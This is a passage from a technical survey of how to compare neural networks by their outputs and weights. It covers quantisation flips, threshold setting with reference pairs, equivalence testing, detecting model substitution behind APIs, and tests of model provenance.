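Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed copies, most of them made by *quantisation*, which stores numbers such as the weights with fewer bits. They counted *flips*, the questions on which a copy's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, flips and KL divergence ranked the copies almost identically (rank correlation 0.981). Accuracy was much less informative. As they removed more of a model's last layers, the model's accuracy changed little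 while the number of flips rose almost linearly.

Flips and KL divergence probably agree here because the copies differ from their originals in similar ways. A quantised model's log-probabilities looked like the original's with random noise added, and more noise raises both measures. Models that differ in other ways may be harder to rank. As an earlier example showed, a copy with many small changes can rank above or below a copy with a few large ones, depending on the measure.

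### How certain a rank is

Suppose copy A disagrees with the original on 30 of 1,000 inputs and copy B on 36, with 20 of those inputs in common. Only the other 10 and 16 help show which copy is closer to the original. The disagreement rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(10 + 16)/1,000, or 0.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6 points, so the result doesn't show which copy is closer. Treating the two counts as independent would ignore the shared inputs and give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too large.

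With more models, one can draw a new set of 1,000 inputs from the original set, allowing repeats, and rank all the models again. After a few thousand repetitions, one can report that a model ranked between second and fifth in 95% of them, which is more useful than reporting that it ranked third.

Redrawing the inputs doesn't show how much the ranking would change if someone compressed or trained the models again. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this for GPTQ and AWQ, two quantisation methods that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed models with both methods, using the same five random samples for each, and compared their accuracy in eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing only the sample changed which method scored higher.

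### Choosing the nearest model or a diverse ensemble

When models are ranked by how similar their outputs are, the nearest model is often a relative. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares language models by how often they give each possible single-token answer. Among 163 models with at least one relative in the collection, 59.5% had a nearest model from the same documented family, against 18.4% expected by chance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) ranked possible parents of fine-tuned models by how often each candidate chose the same next token as the fine-tuned model on 3,000 random prompts. The true parent came first for 93% of the models in one collection and 89% in another.

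If several candidates are close, returning all of them is safer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a procedure designed to include every true relative at a chosen confidence level. In a test with two relatives among 50 candidates and a confidence level of 95%, it achieved 96% coverage and returned 2.1 models on average.

These tests concern ancestry, and the most similar model isn't necessarily the best replacement. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes suggest searching a repository for a network that is similar to one's own but more accurate. They tested whether similarity scores could identify networks that do the same task, which is only the first step of such a search.

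An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several networks, and there the aim is usually to find accurate networks that differ. For networks that predict quantities, function-space distance gives the exact benefit of averaging two of them. If y is the correct output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \tfrac{f+g}{2} - y\Big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\lVert f-y\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert g-y\rVert^2\Big) - \tfrac{1}{4}\,d(f,g)^2.$$

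For example, if both networks have a mean squared error of 0.10 and their squared distance is 0.12, their average has an error of 0.07. Among equally accurate networks to average with f, the most distant is therefore the best. But distance alone is a bad guide. If a network has an error of 0.30 and its mistakes are unrelated to those of f, its squared distance from f is 0.40, and the average of the two has an error of 0.10, no better than f alone.

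The accuracy of a majority vote depends on more than the classifiers' individual accuracies and pairwise disagreements. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes, each is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and each pair shares 4 mistakes. Every pair then disagrees on 12 inputs. If all three are wrong on the same 4 inputs, the majority is wrong only on those 4. If each pair shares a different 4, the majority is wrong on 12, which is worse than any of the three classifiers alone. Pairwise scores can suggest candidate ensembles, but the choice between them should be based on each ensemble's error on held-out data.

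### Networks that move apart while they improve

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues compared the paths that networks take through weight space and function space. For each of the three CIFAR-10 training runs described earlier, they saved the weights and the outputs on a batch of validation images after every pass through the training data. They plotted all the saved versions as points on a plane, preserving the distances between them as well as possible.

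The three networks started far apart on the plot of weight distances and moved further apart. On the plot of function distances, they started at almost the same point, followed largely the same path at first, and separated only late in training. They probably started so close in function because untrained classifiers tend to give every class a similar probability, whatever their weights.

The distance between weights was also a poor guide to how fast one network's function was changing. For most of training, passes that changed the weights more tended to change the function less. The function kept changing after the test error levelled off at about the 60th pass, as it did in the modular addition network.

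Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a more complicated pattern in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size. They calculated the per-token KL divergence between models that differed only in their seed, averaged over 4,662 tokens from the Pile, at checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000.

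| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly the same probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that begin to depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens that depend on text further back | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

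The models' loss fell almost steadily throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the networks approached the true distribution of text while moving away from each other. This can happen because they can approach the same target from different directions. If two people start together 10 kilometres north of a town, and one ends up 5 kilometres east of it and the other 5 kilometres west, both are closer to the town but they are now 10 kilometres apart.

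The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Divergence also varies widely between tokens, which an average doesn't show. In a list of individual predictions, it ranged from 0.01 for the end of a word such as "options" to 2.87 for the capital letters "LEY", with 0.41 in the middle. Models trained from different seeds ended up relatively close on frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the", but on rare tokens they differed more than before training.

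Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. In BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, they could check only the last two phases, because the saved versions skip the first 20,000 training steps. They warn that the fastest changes happen while the learning rate is still rising, which may have affected the pattern.

The results for the largest size also include seed 3, which is in four of the ten possible pairs. Kishino and colleagues left this seed out of their own study because its training loss had jumped. A faulty run would probably make the largest models look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why their similarity recovered faster.

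The choice of measure can change how training appears to progress. Earlier studies correlated the log-probabilities that two models gave to each correct token. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this correlation is near zero for two untrained models with different seeds, because their small differences are random, even though both give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Judged by correlation, the models would therefore seem to start out unrelated, although the KL divergence between them is small.

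Kishino and colleagues followed single Pythia models late in training, from step 120,000 to 130,000. The squared distance between the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The KL divergence grew more slowly, roughly as the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps multiplied it by about 1.6. The exponent rose with model size, from 0.15 for 410 million weights to 0.33 for 6.9 billion.

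They suggest that the weights drift among settings with nearly the same function, and mention that one reason such settings exist is that neurons can be reordered. Reordering alone seems unlikely to cause the drift, since the weights would have to change a lot to reach another equivalent order. A more plausible cause is that small changes in some directions barely affect the outputs.

### Why a threshold needs reference pairs

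Kishino and colleagues also measured the KL divergence for many kinds of model pairs on the same texts, which gives a scale for judging new scores.

| Pair | Typical divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Models that differ only in their seed | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model and its 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
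| A model and its 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

On these figures, a rule that counts anything below 0.2 as a copy would flag separately trained models and miss a typical fine-tuned or quantised copy. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the models with different seeds were all small Pythia models trained on the Pile, which also supplied the test texts, while the quantised models were 50 popular models of various types. This is another reason to measure reference pairs that resemble the case in question.

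A suitable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the threshold is for, and fix the measure and the probe set.
2. Measure unrelated pairs. The most useful are networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, because they are the easiest to mistake for copies.
3. Measure pairs known to be related, such as a network and its fine-tuned, pruned or quantised copies.
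4. For each possible cut, count the unrelated pairs it would flag and the related pairs it would miss, and choose according to which mistake costs more.
5. Test the cut on networks that played no part in choosing it.

Suppose a company wants to detect copies of its image classifier by measuring how much they disagree with the original. It trains 40 networks from new seeds and makes 100 modified copies.

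| Flag if disagreement is below | Unrelated networks flagged, of 40 | Copies missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 30 |
| 4% | 1 | 14 |
| 5% | 3 | 6 |
| 6% | 9 | 2 |

A false accusation would be expensive, so the company chooses the 4% threshold. It then tests this threshold on 40 new unrelated networks and 100 new copies, flagging 2 of the unrelated networks and missing 17 copies. The company should report these new rates, 5% false positives and 17% missed copies, because it chose the threshold to suit the first set of networks. Still, 2 out of 40 is compatible with an actual false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated networks with no false alarms.

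The chance that a flagged network is a copy also depends on how common copies are. If the company checks 10,000 networks and 100 are copies, it will catch about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in seven flagged networks would be a copy, so a flag could justify a closer look but not a lawsuit.

Comparing every pair among 25 trained networks saves money on training, but the 300 pairs are not independent evidence. One badly trained network affects 24 of them, or 8%, so uncertainty estimates should resample whole networks rather than pairs. The final test must also use networks that were not used to choose the threshold. Splitting the 25 into groups of 13 and 12 leaves 78 pairs for choosing the threshold and 66 for testing it. The other 156 pairs contain one network from each group, so they go unused.

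Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, set the threshold by comparing the reference model with n independently trained models. They flag a suspect only if it is more similar to the reference than all of those models are. An unrelated suspect is just one more independently trained model, so its chance of being the most similar is at most 1/(n + 1). A 5% false-positive rate therefore needs 19 independent models. Thakur and Khoury stress that descendants of one model don't count separately, so the number of independent ancestors limits what the test can establish.

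### Compressed models that keep their accuracy

A compressed model can answer many questions differently from the original even when its accuracy has hardly changed, although developers often call the two equivalent on the basis of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original's, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the figures for multiple-choice questions by another 20% to 40%.

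Many wrong answers become right because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. When Dutta and colleagues reduced a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights to 4 bits per weight, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, as did 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose such a model starts with 60% of its answers right, and 40% of the changed wrong answers change to the right option. It loses 3.0 points and regains 2.1, so its accuracy drops by only 0.9 points although 5.1% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. On a test of open-ended conversation graded by a language model, the copies with many flips also wrote worse answers.

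Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a model and its compressed copy on one task, with models of up to 405 billion weights. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of answers that flipped was 12%. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

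He also examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had stated beforehand how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Failing to detect a difference doesn't establish equivalence, because a small enough test detects nothing. Singh recommends declaring a margin m and claiming equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely between −m and m. Each question adds 1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so its variance depends on the share of flips p. If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

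$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}.$$

Establishing equivalence within 2 points takes about 1,855 questions if 12% of the answers flip, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. Most published tests were too small. Even among newer copies from one company, which flip fewer answers, only 17% of the comparisons could establish equivalence within 2 points. Another 6% showed a clear difference, and the rest showed neither.

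A copy that flips 17% of the answers can still pass if the test has enough questions. Singh therefore wants developers to report flips as well. Users who need a copy to give the same answers should set the margin on disagreement instead.

The smallest useful threshold for disagreement is the amount that appears between two runs of the uncompressed model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this by grouping and ordering the inputs differently in the second run, since rounding can then change a few close decisions. The scoring method can have an even larger effect. When Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%.

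### Checking which model a service is running

Customers who send prompts to a company's language model over the internet can't easily tell whether a cheaper model is answering. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the two distributions of answers differ. To set the threshold, they repeatedly compare two samples from the trusted copy and find the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

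The test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation when it used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. If all 31 had matched the trusted copies, the test would likely have raised one or two false alarms, so most of the 11 probably differed.

A service's outputs can differ from the reference model's for legitimate reasons, though. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable provider. It also found that on smaller models, the test's detection rate for quantisation was usually barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. With enough samples, a test for exactly equal distributions will also flag differences too small to matter to customers.

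*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how surprising each answer is under the advertised model. It then adjusts for *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are, to remove any shift that affects them all, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. To set the threshold for this count, the developers generated answers from the real model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, found the count that only 5% of samples exceeded under each one, and used the highest.

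They then tested it on 26 real services that they had classified as honest, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform. When the same substitute came from another provider, the detection rate was 69%. Two older methods, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no 10% substitutions when their thresholds had to allow for the same variation in honest services.

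*IMMACULATE* (2026) tests individual requests and reports a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. This rate is an estimate from a curve fitted to the most extreme honest scores, because the few thousand honest requests tested produced no false alarms. Such a low rate makes even weak detection useful. The method catches at least 1.3% of requests answered by a quantised model, so if requests are independent, testing 300 of them would reveal the quantised model 98% of the time, with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. But the 0.3% figure relies on extending the curve beyond the data.

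### Similar function and shared origin

A fine-tuned model may behave quite differently from its parent, and two models trained separately on similar text may behave alike. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Llama 2 and eight other models with the same architecture. The table gives the logarithm of the divergence, and a lower number means more similar outputs.

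| Model | Descended from Llama 2? | Log divergence from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 |

Pairing each descendant with each unrelated model in this list gives 16 pairs. The descendant is the closer of the two to Llama 2 in only 7 of them, so no threshold on this score could separate the two groups.

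Tests that infer a model's origin from its outputs therefore need a better baseline or better questions. As a baseline, Nikolić and colleagues use *control models*, which are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. They flag a possible parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more than every control does. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the flagged parents were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents. These figures depend heavily on the controls. In the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the flagged parents were correct when the test used only four random controls instead of 57.

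Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem. In the same collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of true parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95% to 92%. The statistical test only checks whether the suspect is more similar to one model than to the others, so with more data it can detect slight similarities that have nothing to do with descent.

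To test whether one model derives from another, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly, with confidence, and in a way that unrelated models rarely do. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of one model gave the same answer as the original 32 times and an unrelated model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the numbers were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs, the method detected 87.8% of the related ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the pairs came from only 56 models, so the 1% is less certain than it would be with 770 independent pairs. Selecting questions this way helps to establish origin, but it would distort an estimate of how similar two models are in ordinary use.

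If the weights are available, the order of the neurons can reveal a shared origin, although a measure of function must ignore it. Random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and ordinary training treats all hidden neurons alike. Neuron 17 of one model therefore has no special connection to neuron 17 of a model trained from an independent start, though it usually does to neuron 17 of a fine-tuned copy. Zhu and colleagues match the neurons of two models and calculate the probability that the matching would follow the original numbering so closely by chance. This gives an exact p-value, so a 5% threshold flags 5% of independent pairs. Among 21 models, all 69 related pairs had p-values so close to zero that a far stricter threshold would still catch them.

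Someone could try to hide a copied model by shuffling its neurons, so Zhu and colleagues added a second test for layers in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It matches the neurons once for each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling doesn't affect this agreement. The test's p-values aren't guaranteed to be valid, but they behaved as they should on 141 unrelated pairs. For two models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, the test gave p-values from 0.81 to 0.03 at four points in training. A 5% threshold would have flagged the lowest as related, which is not surprising among so many comparisons. The p-values for related pairs were again close to zero.

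Thakur and Khoury multiply the weight matrices within each block of a residual network, which cancels the effects of reordering and rescaling neurons, so they don't need to match neurons between models. They also subtract a component that trained residual networks tend to share, since it would make unrelated models look alike. Their score separated related from unrelated models perfectly in two benchmarks, although one benchmark's 45 pairs of small language models involved only three original models. It also correctly classified three descendants of Llama 2 and seven independently trained models.

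Pairs of real models with a known history are hard to find. *modelDNA* (2026) reports no false positives among its simulated control networks. For real models, it takes the parentage from the publishers' technical reports and release notes, because the tool is meant to check the parent listed on a download page.

Zhu and colleagues, like Thakur and Khoury, count a *distilled* model as unrelated to its teacher. Such a model starts from fresh random weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. It may have almost the same function as the teacher, but none of its weights come from the teacher, so an owner who objects to imitation can't rely on a weight test to find it.
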